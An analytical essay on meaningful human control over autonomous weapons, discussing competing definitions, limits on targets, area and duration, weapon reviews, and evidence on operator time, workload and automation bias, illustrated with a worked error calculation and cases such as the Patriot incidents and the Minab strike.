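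Control can be effective in two senses. The weapon may do what a person decides, or the attack may turn out well regardless of whether a person decided anything. In the second sense, control can become more effective when it is taken away from people. The United States gave the example of a US Air Force system that achieves the desired result by taking control from the pilot for a few seconds when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then giving it back once the danger has passed.

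This supports the American claim that automation can carry out human intentions better than manual control, but it is a less useful guide to choosing targets. Designers can safely assume that a pilot doesn't want to crash, whereas a commander may not know whether a truck is worth destroying until somebody has seen what is next to it.

International lawyers already use "effective control" as a test of legal responsibility. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a court can hold superiors criminally liable for the acts of subordinates under their "effective command and control". In other areas of law, responsibility often depends on "effective" or "overall" control. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) explains that these adjectives signal that only a substantive level of control counts.

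A weapons treaty that adopted the term could borrow some of that established meaning. However, the meaning would fit poorly because command responsibility concerns power over people, including the power to prevent or punish their crimes. A commander can discipline a soldier who fires on civilians, but the only equivalent for a munition is to stop it or withdraw it from service.

### Judgement without control, and control without judgement

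The United States prefers "judgment" to "control" because it regards them as separate. In its 2018 example, an operator has meaningful control over every aspect of a weapon but exercises little judgement, because he or she approves the strikes it recommends by reflexively pressing a button. Automation can also improve judgement by taking over basic tasks, which gives the operator more time to understand the situation. The United States considered that the term "human control" "risks obscuring the genuine challenges" of combining people and machines.

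The opposite failure, sound judgement without control, is also possible. An officer watching video from the truck-hunter sees that the trucks ahead are full of refugees and rightly concludes that the attack must stop, but cannot send the munition a command. This might still comply with a rule that mentioned only judgement, particularly if the officer had also judged carefully before launch.

"Involvement" is weaker than "control" or "judgement", since a technician who loads the munition is involved in the attack. "Oversight" suggests someone who watches the machine's work and may or may not have the power to correct it. Yet armed forces use these nouns in similar formulas. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes a British military publication that refers to "appropriate human oversight", and a British policy document that promises "meaningful human control" through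 "context-appropriate human involvement". The policy document treats involvement as the means and control as the result. NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Allied officers might have to work under all of these formulas in the same operation.

Article 36 chose the word "control" without rejecting judgement. Its 2017 paper described control as the mechanism that transmits human judgement into the working of a technology. Examining control therefore means asking how a commander's decision reaches the munition, which involves the display, the settings, the commander's knowledge of the place, and how engineers developed and maintained the system. On this account, the officer who sees the refugees has judgement but lacks control, because no mechanism carries that judgement to the weapon.

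Article 36 and the United States both consider pressing a button on cue inadequate, but only the United States would call it control, so their disagreement is partly about wording. The directive also requires much of what Article 36 calls control, including an understandable display, clear procedures for deactivation, and limits on time and area.

The practical disagreement is about what must happen after launch, and changing the noun does not resolve it. At the May 2025 consultation, several states distinguished judgement from control, but they drew the line in different places, as Varella reported:

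| State | Judgement | Control |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Deciding when, how and under what conditions to employ the weapon | Direct operation of the weapon, with human oversight throughout targeting |
| Australia | Decisions by commanders, including whether to use a particular weapon in an operation | Measures that determine the weapon's effects, including design, testing and set parameters |
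| United Kingdom | The ability to decide, or form an objective opinion, about what action to take | The means of intervening across the weapon's life and controlling its effects in use |
| Mexico | A legal and ethical evaluation of the weapon and its expected use | Power over the weapon's operation, especially its effects |

South Africa sees control as something that happens during targeting, while Australia thinks much of it can happen in a laboratory years earlier. A carefully tested munition that searches for targets unattended inside a small area could be well controlled in the Australian sense but hardly controlled in the South African one. Germany drew a less sharp distinction, saying that human control includes an element of judgement.

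The rolling text uses both "judgement" and "control". The United States objected to combining them "in a single package", arguing that this leaves more room for interpretation. It probably does, but using both terms also covers two kinds of failure: the person pressing the button, who lacks judgement, and the officer without a link, who lacks control.

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven went further in separating control from the operator. In 2018 they proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, neither of which requires anyone to watch the system. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. Under the tracing condition, its actions must be traceable to at least one designer or user who understands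 what the system can do and appreciates their own moral responsibility for it.

Suppose the commander who launches the truck-hunting munition has good reason to spare civilians. To satisfy the tracking condition, the munition must hold fire when a school bus pulls up beside an army truck. If it attacks anyway, it fails the condition, even if an operator is watching the video throughout. The ship's gun might satisfy both conditions with nobody at the console, if it reliably ignores airliners and the captain who switched it to automatic understood the risks and accepted responsibility for them.

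The tracing condition suits the way armed forces already work. In the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, Ekelhof describes an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night. Planners and legal advisers have already checked the target and estimated the harm to civilians. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the satellite-guided bombs, and the pilot presses the switch without seeing the compound. Ekelhof argues that whether the pilot has meaningful control may be the wrong question, because control is distributed among many people at different stages of targeting. The strike can be traced to the planners' understanding even if the pilot knew little.

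The planners chose that compound, however, while nobody chooses the individual trucks that the munition will hit. Control over the munition therefore depends more on tracking, which is difficult because a truck's military value depends on the course of the campaign, and the munition's sensors cannot measure that. Engineers may be able to meet the tracking condition only if commanders confine the munition to situations where the reasons for striking the trucks are unlikely to change.

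Tracing also leaves open which person must understand the weapon. An engineer at the manufacturer might satisfy the condition while the commander has only a vague idea of what the munition will do. That would fit poorly with IHL, which places its duties on those who plan or decide upon an attack. A treaty based on this account would need to require at least one of those people to have the necessary understanding.

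### Control over a weapon, an attack or the use of force

A formula for human control also needs an object, meaning the thing that humans are supposed to control. Control over the weapon is the narrowest option, and it directs attention to steering, displays and off-switches. In Ekelhof's example, a pilot flies the aircraft and releases the bombs, but somebody else made most of the decisions that determine whether the strike is lawful. A rule about the weapon alone could leave out those decisions.

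It could also overlook software. *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the software which directs drones can itself select and engage targets, and that Directive 3000.09 should treat it as an autonomous weapon system in its own right. If a program chooses a truck and sends its position to the nearest drone, the drone only attacks the target it has received. On a narrow view, the drone is therefore not autonomous, and the program is not a weapon. CSIS wants the United States to adopt autonomy faster, but campaigners for restrictions have the same worry. Article 36's *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons* warns that the draft's reference to "an integrated combination" might imply that all the functions must be in one physical unit.

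"The use of force" avoids this problem. Human Rights Watch favoured it in 2020 because it covers algorithms at any stage of targeting and does not require treaty drafters to foresee every future technology. The term also appears in human rights law, so a rule using it could apply to police as well as armies. The United States also refers to "the use of force" in its own formula, but with "judgment" in place of "control".

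The use of force is too broad a thing to require control over, because a government could say that it controlled the use of force when ministers had approved a month-long campaign. Article 36's original phrase, control "over individual attacks", ties human decisions to something smaller, provided states do not count a month of strikes as one attack. The December 2025 draft requires judgement and control to ensure that the "use and effects" of the weapons comply with the law, a link that Article 36 considers central to the whole text. "Effects" extends the requirement to what happens after launch, so a commander who chose the munition carefully but could not limit what it hit would have controlled its use but not its effects.

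## Limits on the weapon, the target, the area and the time

A commander controls the effects of an autonomous weapon mainly by limiting, before launch, what it may strike, where, for how long and with what warhead. Article 36 (2013) made this point in a November memo for the CCW, which located human control in the programming of the weapon's target parameters and sensors, and in the area and time in which the weapon operates on its own.

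In its 2016 background paper, Article 36 set out four key elements of human control:

1. Predictable, reliable and transparent technology.
2. Accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the context of use.
3. Timely human judgement and action, with the potential for timely intervention.
4. Accountability to a certain standard.

Engineers build the first element into the weapon. The others depend largely on the armed forces that use it, but the weapon and its setting determine how hard they are to achieve. The crew of the ship's gun needs to know about a few kilometres of sea for the next few minutes, while the commander who releases the truck-hunting munition needs to know about a whole district for an afternoon. The scheme in Article 36's *A structure for regulating 'autonomy' in weapons systems* (2019) would not require states to settle what "autonomy"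 or "human control" means before regulating the parameters that people must understand and manage.

### Predictability and the target profile

Article 36 distinguishes three properties of the technology. A predictable weapon responds in ways that people can expect. A reliable weapon rarely fails and is designed to fail safely. A transparent weapon makes sense to its ordinary users. The truck-hunter might have all three properties on a test range and still surprise its commander over a town, because what it hits depends on which vehicles drive past.

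*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, points out that the effects of even a simple machine with fixed rules ("if x happens, do y") vary with its surroundings. A manufacturer who calls a weapon predictable therefore needs to specify the conditions in which the prediction holds. The report says users should have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in the specific environment of use. It does not put a figure on "reasonable", and it accepts that engineers can never foresee a system's behaviour in every situation.

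The target profile determines what the weapon can mistake for a target. In *Target profiles*, Moyes (2019) considers it as a basis for new rules. In a summary of that paper, *‘Target profiles’ as a basis for rules*, Moyes (2019) calls the profile a technical necessity for such systems and a basis on which operators understand what a system can do. Article 36's 2013 memo used the term "proxy indicators", a reminder that the sensor detects heat or shape, not military status.

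A limit on targets has to specify both the type of object and how narrowly the target profile describes it. The type matters because some objects change status. For this reason, the ICRC would allow only targets that are military by nature. Earlier UN drafts contained this limit.

A narrower target profile matches fewer civilian objects, but a match does not show what an object is being used for. An army truck evacuating a hospital may match the profile exactly. Programmers can add a list of places the weapon must not strike, such as schools, but only if they know where those places are. Armies also have a reason to prefer broad profiles, because a very narrow one might miss a truck that is damaged or under a camouflage net.

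In its 2017 guidance for weapon reviews, Article 36 asks officials to establish which military objects fit a profile, which other objects or people fit it, and how reliable the matching is in different operating conditions. It leaves them to decide how many civilian objects can fit a profile before it is too broad.

### Area and duration

A commander can know less about each place in a larger area, but size alone is a poor measure of how hard it is to control a weapon there. Article 36 notes that a commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a smaller area of land. Boulanin and colleagues consider how predictable the surroundings are, how well users can observe them, whether users can keep civilians out, and whether an enemy can interfere. By these criteria, a weapon may be easier to control in ten square kilometres of fenced and watched desert than in one city block.

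Armed forces can also change the setting by declaring exclusion zones at sea and in the air, or by putting up barriers and warning signs on land. Boulanin and colleagues report that fences and signs proved ineffective at reducing the risks of landmines to civilians, which suggests caution about relying on such measures. If states allow weapons to search large areas where there are no civilians, they will have to specify who checks that this is still true, and how often.

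A limit on duration has to cover the whole period from activation to the last possible strike. According to Article 36, control declines during this period because people and objects enter or leave the area and the commander's intentions may change. The commander's information may also be old at the start. If the latest pictures of a road were taken six hours before launch, they will be more than six hours old by the end of even a half-hour search.

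Some weapons already search for much longer. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, report that the Harpy NG, a munition that hunts radars, can fly over an assigned area for up to nine hours without anyone having to intervene. A radar is a much better target for such a weapon than a truck, but civilians may still come near it in that time. The ICRC expects users to account for all relevant changes they could reasonably foresee between activation and strike, which becomes harder with every hour.

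Limits on area and time also need a means of enforcement. Boulanin and colleagues suggest fail-safe mechanisms that make a weapon stop, return or destroy itself when it malfunctions or exceeds its permitted area or time. Article 36 and the ICRC both want limits on area and duration, but neither gives a maximum in square kilometres or hours, and a single maximum is unlikely to suit both the open sea and a town.

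### Number of strikes, physical effects and changes after activation

A munition with one warhead can make only one mistaken strike, but a system with twenty can repeat the mistake until somebody notices or it runs out of warheads. The first strike may also change the situation for later ones, for example if survivors surrender or ambulances arrive. Boulanin and colleagues would therefore expect a user to know the type and number of munitions that a system can deliver in an attack.

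States would still have to agree on what counts as one system. An army that launches twenty single-use munitions together could describe them as twenty systems that each strike once, or as one system that strikes twenty times. Article 36 favours looking at the wider system, since a system's parts may be spread over several platforms. This supports the second description, at least if the munitions share targeting information.

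A warhead's effects matter more when nobody knows where it will explode. Someone who releases a searching munition can't consider what stands next to a particular target, as they could when bombing a chosen building, so they have to consider the worst place in the area where it might find a match. Article 36 contrasts a heavy explosive that has a large blast and fragmentation radius with an explosively formed projectile, which applies force much more narrowly. A commander using the narrower weapon needs to know less about each target's surroundings. Officials would have to judge whether the effects are "appropriate" given the uncertainty about time and place, and Article 36 does not suggest a maximum radius.

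All these limits depend on the weapon behaving as it did in testing. Some systems use machine learning to adapt how they select and strike targets after activation, and Boulanin and colleagues note that people have called them "unpredictable by design". A munition that learned from its first hour over a town might become better at recognising army trucks, or it might start to target farm lorries as well. Either way, the test results would no longer describe it. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain.

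Changes between missions raise a similar problem. Article 36 would require a new review if, for example, an army reconfigured a human-controlled armed drone to take targeting instructions from a separate computer. It also warns that a software change could fundamentally alter human control. Armed forces update software constantly, so somebody has to decide which updates are significant enough to require another review.

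### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how some of these parameters combine. All the numbers are invented.

Suppose a munition searches an area of A square kilometres for T hours. At the start, there are d civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and r more arrive per square kilometre per hour. The munition wrongly matches each civilian vehicle to its target profile with probability p. Over the whole search it examines A(d + rT) civilian vehicles, so the expected number of wrong matches is:

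A(d + rT)p

Let d and r both be 0.5. With p = 0.02, the munition misclassifies one civilian vehicle in fifty as an army truck. With p = 0.002, its profile is ten times more selective.

| Area (square km) | Time (hours) | Chance of wrongly matching each vehicle | Expected wrong matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.02 | 11 |
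| 100 | 10 | 0.002 | 1.1 |

The largest search covers 25 times the area of the smallest. Searching for longer also raises the number of civilian vehicles examined in each square kilometre from 0.75 to 5.5. Together, they multiply the expected errors by about 183, so a profile that is ten times more selective still leaves about 18 times as many. To get back to 0.06 expected errors by improving the profile alone, engineers would have to reduce the error rate to about one vehicle in 9,000. A commander who kept the original profile and the ten-hour search would have to shrink the area to about half a square kilometre.

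The calculation assumes that the munition examines every civilian vehicle exactly once, that vehicles arrive at a steady rate in proportion to the area, and that the error rate is the same for all of them. But arrivals might depend more on the number of roads than on the area, and the error rate might rise in fog or when the enemy uses decoys. The formula also counts matches, not strikes or deaths. A munition with one warhead could not act on all eleven wrong matches, though it might well strike a civilian vehicle before it found an army truck.

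An average also doesn't show whether errors occur independently or in clusters. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong match is about 6% in the smallest search, about 67% in the largest search with the selective profile, and almost 100% in the largest search with the original profile. But if the sensor always mistakes one common model of delivery van for a target, the munition might make no errors on most days and dozens on a day when many of those vans are on the road.

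Even perfect estimates would not show what number of wrong matches is acceptable. An army that carried out 183 searches with only 0.06 expected wrong matches each should expect eleven in total, the same as in the single large search. The acceptable number might depend on how often human crews misidentify trucks, or on whether an operator could check each match without much delay. If such a check is feasible, the law on precautions may require it even for a very accurate munition.

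The calculation also could not determine whether harm to bystanders is proportionate, because the law has no formula for proportionality. A commander could use the calculation to compare two plans, but would still have to judge whether either is lawful.

### Three ways of turning limits into a verdict

Article 36's 2017 guidance leaves the decision to the officials who review weapons. Because its tests interact, the officials might approve the invented munition for use over four square kilometres for half an hour, but not for the ten-hour search. They could also conclude that some configurations of technology are always unacceptable. Article 36 acknowledges that its framework draws no clear line between sufficient and insufficient control. The framework can therefore adapt to weapons not yet designed, but two careful officials could disagree about whether 1.1 expected errors is too many.

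Boulanin and colleagues organise the limits into three types:

- Controls on the weapon's parameters of use, such as the type of target, area, duration and physical effects.
- Controls on the environment, such as keeping civilians out.
- Controls through human–machine interaction, such as supervision and the ability to intervene.

To develop this approach, SIPRI and the ICRC held a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019. The exercises used fictional but realistic cases on land, at sea and in the air, and varied factors such as the presence of civilians, the target profile and the weapon's reliance on machine learning. Boulanin and colleagues concluded that no single combination of controls was likely to suit every case. They proposed choosing controls to suit the weapon, the environment and the user, and strengthening some controls where others are weak. For example, if an enemy could jam the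 link to the truck-hunter, its users would need a fail-safe mechanism and tighter limits on targets, because they could not rely on intervening.

Two groups of experts at the workshop supported all three types of control despite their different views of the technology. Some thought that better machines would eventually need less human control, and saw the three types as responses to technical shortcomings that engineers might one day overcome. Others thought IHL required human judgement however capable the machines became. A treaty based on their agreement might therefore come under pressure as the machines improved.

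Boulanin and colleagues expect attacks to need all three types of control in most foreseeable circumstances. They accept that a weapon aimed only at objects might sometimes not need supervision, if the other controls make it sufficiently certain that the weapon will not endanger protected people or objects. This is more specific than a general call for control, but nobody has established how much a commander should reduce the area of an attack to compensate for an unreliable video link.

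Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, use rules instead. They adapt a scale of human control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

- L1: a person selects and engages targets and initiates every attack.
- L2: a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
- L3: a program selects targets and a person must approve each one before the attack.
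- L4: a program selects and engages targets while a person supervises and can abort the attack.
- L5: a program selects and engages targets without further human involvement after activation.

Each rule sets the required level of control according to what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works. For instance, if a weapon has a purely defensive role against objects and operates in a sufficiently structured setting, a person must be able to supervise it and override its choices (L4). By default, every weapon needs L1 or L2. States could permit a lower level of control only by agreeing on an exception for particular weapons and uses.

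The ship's gun would be a good candidate for an exception at L4 when it defends against missiles on the open sea. Amoroso and Tamburrini would push the truck-hunter towards L1 or L2 because it loiters, and would require at least L3 even in a desert without civilians. For the district in the worked example, the expected number of errors would be largely irrelevant under their rules, because a person would have to choose each target.

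Limits on area and time play a smaller part in this approach. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider such "boxed autonomy" insufficient unless the limits are so tight that each targeting decision can reliably be traced to a person. They accept a salvo of missiles fired at a line of tanks that a person has already identified, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. They are more wary of the British Brimstone missile when it searches for targets inside a "kill box" that an operator has drawn. Because the missile cannot loiter, the operator must believe the box contains valid targets, but the missile selects which objects to hit.

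Armed forces may share this caution. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, an earlier version of the Brimstone, which worked only autonomously, was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a modification that would let a person select targets by laser.

Amoroso and Tamburrini's method gives the clearest verdicts, but its conditions are still somewhat vague. States could argue about whether a harbour is a "sufficiently structured" setting, just as they argue about whether control is "meaningful". Exceptions to the default would also be hard to obtain if states had to agree on them by consensus. A single government can already block new restrictions in the CCW, but under the default it could block permission for a naval gun that many countries already use. This gives military powers a strong reason not to accept the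 default. Amoroso and Tamburrini hope that the chance to negotiate exceptions for defensive systems would reduce this opposition, and it might if states agreed on those exceptions in the treaty itself.

Amoroso and Tamburrini compare their proposals with the ICRC's, which have the opposite default. The ICRC would ban some categories of autonomous weapons and let states use the rest within certain limits. An unforeseen type of weapon would therefore be legal if states used it within those limits, whereas Amoroso and Tamburrini would require L1 or L2 control over it until states agreed otherwise.

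### Weapon reviews and the need for a legal duty

Officials could use any of these methods in a weapon review. Boulanin and colleagues want reviewers involved while engineers are still designing the weapon. If a review finds that users must be able to supervise the weapon, engineers need to provide a suitable interface, which is easier to do before production begins.

Some governments would rely on national weapons reviews instead of a new treaty. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe a "compliance-based" approach that Switzerland proposed, under which states would use strict national reviews to make sure autonomous weapons complied with international law. It gained wide support among military powers.

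The main objection is that reviewers in different countries may apply very different criteria, and that a country may change its own. Amoroso and Tamburrini regard the US directive as a remarkable example of differentiated rules, but they point out that it allows senior officials to override its policy. A weapon that fails a review today might pass a few years later without any technical improvement. They doubt that exchanging best practice would prevent this, and they want states to notify one another of proposed exceptions and give their reasons.

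Article 36 accepts that national weapon reviews are not enough, but wants to keep them. It argues that reviews apply existing law and do not create new standards. An official who thinks the truck-hunter's search area is too large needs a legal rule that makes human control a condition of approval. Without one, the official has no specific basis to demand the necessary information, and the manufacturer can reply that no law sets a limit. Article 36 therefore wants states to adopt a legal duty to ensure human control first, then apply it through weapon reviews. It expects even a broadly worded duty to make reviews more consistent and encourage more states to conduct them.

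This is a good answer to the claim that reviews make a new rule unnecessary, but it only partly solves the problem of inconsistency. Unless states also agreed on common limits, officials in one country might accept an expected error of 1.1 vehicles under a common duty while officials in another refused 0.06.

### How "an attack" could stretch

If people must control "individual attacks", the size of an attack also limits the weapon. Article 36 fears that this limit could gradually loosen. As weapons become able to search further and for longer, armed forces may start to describe larger operations as single attacks. Each extension could look modest compared with the last, and lawyers could approve the whole operation based on its broad expected results even if some of the strikes would be unlawful on their own.

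In the worked example, 183 small searches and one large search with the same profile have the same expected number of errors. But each small search requires its own decision to launch, which gives the commander an opportunity to look at new information, notice that the munition is mistaking delivery vans for army trucks, and stop. The large search requires only one decision. The expected number of errors does not measure this advantage of small searches, which would disappear if the commander approved all 183 launches without looking at the new information.

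Article 36 would require a new human judgement before a machine proceeds from one attack to the next, and human authorisation before it sets its own military objective. These rules work only if states can tell where one attack ends, and existing law leaves that unclear.

The disagreement about when an attack begins also affects these limits. Boulanin and colleagues agree with the ICRC that an attack begins when the weapon is activated, because anything in the area that fits the target profile is in direct danger from then on. They cite a 1982 survey in which members of an international society of military lawyers generally felt that a mine constitutes an attack whenever it directly endangers a person. If an attack began only when the weapon detected or selected a target, attacks would stay small, but each would begin after the last human decision.

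If the attack begins at activation, however, a nine-hour search may count as a nine-hour attack, and only limits on the search can keep the attack small. Article 36's fear is partly a prediction, and the ICRC reports that many autonomous weapons are still fixed in place, but the Harpy NG can already search for long periods. Even without agreeing on a general definition of "an attack", states could guard against the danger by setting a maximum area and time for each activation, with different limits for land and sea, and by requiring a new human assessment before the weapon could continue.

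## What the person in control must know and be able to do

A new human assessment before each search is worth little if the person making it has no information to base it on. That person needs information about the target and its surroundings, an understanding of the weapon, training, enough time, a manageable workload, and the power to refuse or stop the attack. Somebody must also be able to establish afterwards what that person knew and decided. Without these things control is nominal, because the person approves the attack without exercising any judgement.

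### Three components of control in existing weapons

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, looked for such requirements in the way armed forces already use weapons. They concluded that control has three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. Operators have sufficient information to ensure that what they do is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
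3. Designers and testers make the weapon controllable, and armed forces train operators properly, so that control over its use is effective.

Horowitz and Scharre consider human control meaningful "in one sense or another" in several very different situations. Soldiers entering a room may have a fraction of a second to tell a civilian from a combatant. A fighter pilot firing at an aircraft beyond visual range may have a few seconds, and relies entirely on sensors and computers. On a planned strike, the pilot may only be carrying out other people's decisions, as in Ekelhof's F-16 example. At least 30 countries have defensive systems like the ship's gun, which people control by setting rules of engagement, switching the system on and supervising it. Horowitz and Scharre do not consider control meaningful when somebody merely presses a button on cue.

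Under the components, a person can rely on others' decisions instead of knowing everything, and whoever made those decisions remains responsible for them. Horowitz and Scharre rule out "blind trust" but do not say how much checking is enough to avoid it.

They argue that a definition of meaningful human control should not exclude weapons that armies use without controversy. States would be unlikely to adopt a definition that did, and it would fail to identify what is new about autonomy. They therefore rejected ICRAC's demand for "full" awareness of the target area and preferred Article 36's "adequate" information. The point about adoption is hard to dispute in a forum that works by consensus. But the point about novelty holds only if people really control existing weapons, and a lack of controversy is weak evidence that they do.

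Horowitz and Scharre made modest claims for the components. CNAS's *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) said they describe control over weapons that are not autonomous, and took no position on whether the CCW should adopt the concept. In an article for Just Security, Horowitz and Scharre called the components "merely a starting point".

### Air-defence crews and "meaningless" control

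A footnote in Horowitz and Scharre's own paper contains a counterexample. Early in the 2003 Iraq War, the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. They cite this as a real case of the accountability gap, in which a weapon strikes the wrong target and nobody may be responsible. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports that three people died. The system's automated tracking and equipment for telling friend from foe had failed. People also made mistakes, and established practice favoured the automated settings.

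In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) argue that such accidents reflect a wider problem with air defences. They catalogued the automated and autonomous features of 28 systems and studied four in detail, all of which had been involved in shooting down civilian or friendly aircraft. As machines took over more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision and were left with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". They had to judge the output of a complicated system with no time to deliberate.

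Bode and Watts call such control meaningless because it lacks substance at the moment of decision and has come to mean less over the years as armed forces have delegated more tasks. At least 89 militaries use air-defence systems. Bode and Watts worry that military practice is setting an unspoken standard for the human role while diplomats in Geneva debate a different one.

This is a strong reply to Horowitz and Scharre. If existing weapons set the standard, and human control over them has been declining, each generation of weapons will lower the standard for the next. Air defence should also be one of the easier cases for human control, because its systems operate within controlled parameters and environments.

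Bode and Watts chose their four cases because something had gone wrong, so they cannot show how often control fails, or whether crews with less automation would have made fewer mistakes. Horowitz and Scharre could also answer that the Patriot's operators lacked proper training or a properly tested system, so the third component was missing. But in that case some existing weapons fail the standard set by the components, and a weapon already in service is not necessarily under human control.

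The earliest of the four cases, in which the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, involved a different kind of mistake. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this output. Any requirement for people to scrutinise a machine's advice therefore has to allow for the risk that they will reject good advice as well as accept bad advice.

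### Knowing the target and the weapon

A person can review a target carefully and still not know a crucial fact about it. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit a primary school in the town of Minab. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026) attributes the strike to American Tomahawk missiles and says it killed at least 157 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to the military compound next door, but a wall had separated the two for at least nine years.

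The strike is relevant here because American planners were using the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources and suggests targets. It did not involve an autonomous weapon searching for targets. Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against military AI, quotes a Bloomberg investigation in which unnamed officials said that staff had reassessed more than a thousand potential targets in days, when similar work had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts. Some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information, and some had relied on it too much.

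Palantir, which makes Maven, says that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reported that the US military had tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, but had not officially acknowledged responsibility for the strike. In October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry, and the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision.

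Even if Petraeus is right, control may have been nominal. A reviewer who sees only the file recommending a target can do little except agree with it. To exercise control, the reviewer needs evidence that could show the file is wrong, such as a recent picture of the playground. States have not defined how recent that evidence must be or who must look for it.

Operators also need to understand the system. Bode and Watts want them to know how it makes targeting decisions and what its known weaknesses are. For the truck-hunting munition, knowing that the sensor confuses a certain delivery van with an army truck would be more useful than being able to explain the mathematics of image recognition. If Bloomberg's sources are right, some of Maven's users were mistaken about something as basic as what the software checked. An army could test operators' understanding by showing them unfamiliar scenes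 and asking them to predict what the weapon would do, but it would still have to decide how many correct predictions were enough.

### Time and workload

Early press reports on the war in Gaza suggested that people had only seconds to decide on strikes against targets generated by Lavender, an Israeli system that searches databases of suspected combatants. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect. Citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, they write that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had accepted. If so, commanders made an important decision before anyone reviewed a particular target. The length of each review would still matter, because the reviewer may be the last person able to catch an error that those confidence levels allowed.

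ICRAC asked for "sufficient time for deliberation" in 2014 without giving a number, and a single number would be hard to defend. Ten seconds may be enough to notice that an aircraft is flying away from the ship, but an hour may be too short to find out who is sleeping in a building. A more workable rule would name the checks the operator must make and allow as long as they take. It could require the operator to look at a current image of the target, examine what is around it and consult a list of protected sites.

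If the operator has no time for those checks, the operator is not controlling the individual strike, and control has to come from limits set before launch. The 2023 paper *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* makes the same point about systems that suddenly hand over to a person. That person was never in control if the design did not give them enough time and awareness to intervene.

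The time available for each target also depends on how many targets there are and how many people review them. Drone Wars UK cites a think tank's figure of "1000 tactical decisions per hour" with Maven. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps used the system with twenty people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand during the invasion of Iraq. If twenty people shared a thousand decisions an hour equally and took no breaks, they would have 72 seconds for each. Many of those decisions would not be about strikes, so this does not estimate how long anyone spends on a target. But it shows how an army could keep a rule that a human must approve every strike, yet make that approval meaningless by sending more targets to the same staff.

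CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that judgement may become "increasingly procedural" when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them. Limiting how many targets each reviewer is given per hour would address this directly, but armed forces would have to give up some of the speed they bought the software for.

### Following and rejecting a machine's advice

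Automation bias can reduce a review to a formality even when the reviewer has information and time. In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on this bias in a military setting, surveying 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

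When the adviser was an AI, people with the least background in AI had an estimated 20% chance of switching, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more background and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI seems to encourage more reliance on it than none. People also switched more often when the task was harder or when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively. But switching is only a mistake if the advice is wrong, and participants had good reason to want help, since on average they got only 2.65 of their five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing.

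Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and separated good advice from bad. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using rounds where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice themselves.

| Result | West Point cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
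| Followed wrong AI advice (share of all rounds analysed) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct AI advice (share of all rounds analysed) | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The figures of 3.9% and 9.0% understate the risk, because they include rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. The estimates in the last row cover only rounds with wrong advice, and adjust for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

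Kahn and colleagues suspect that military education helped, but the experiment could not show this. The cadets had chosen a military career, and they took the survey three years later than the public, when AI was more familiar. Both groups rejected a great deal of correct advice, which does not necessarily show distrust of AI, because some participants may have been confident in their first answer. The cadets' mistakes also put no aircraft at risk.

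Automation bias may be weaker among people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, a 2025 review, counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. Where experts did realistic versions of their own work, the evidence for the bias was much weaker or absent. Soldiers have a stake in the result, but in combat they may be as rushed as the online workers.

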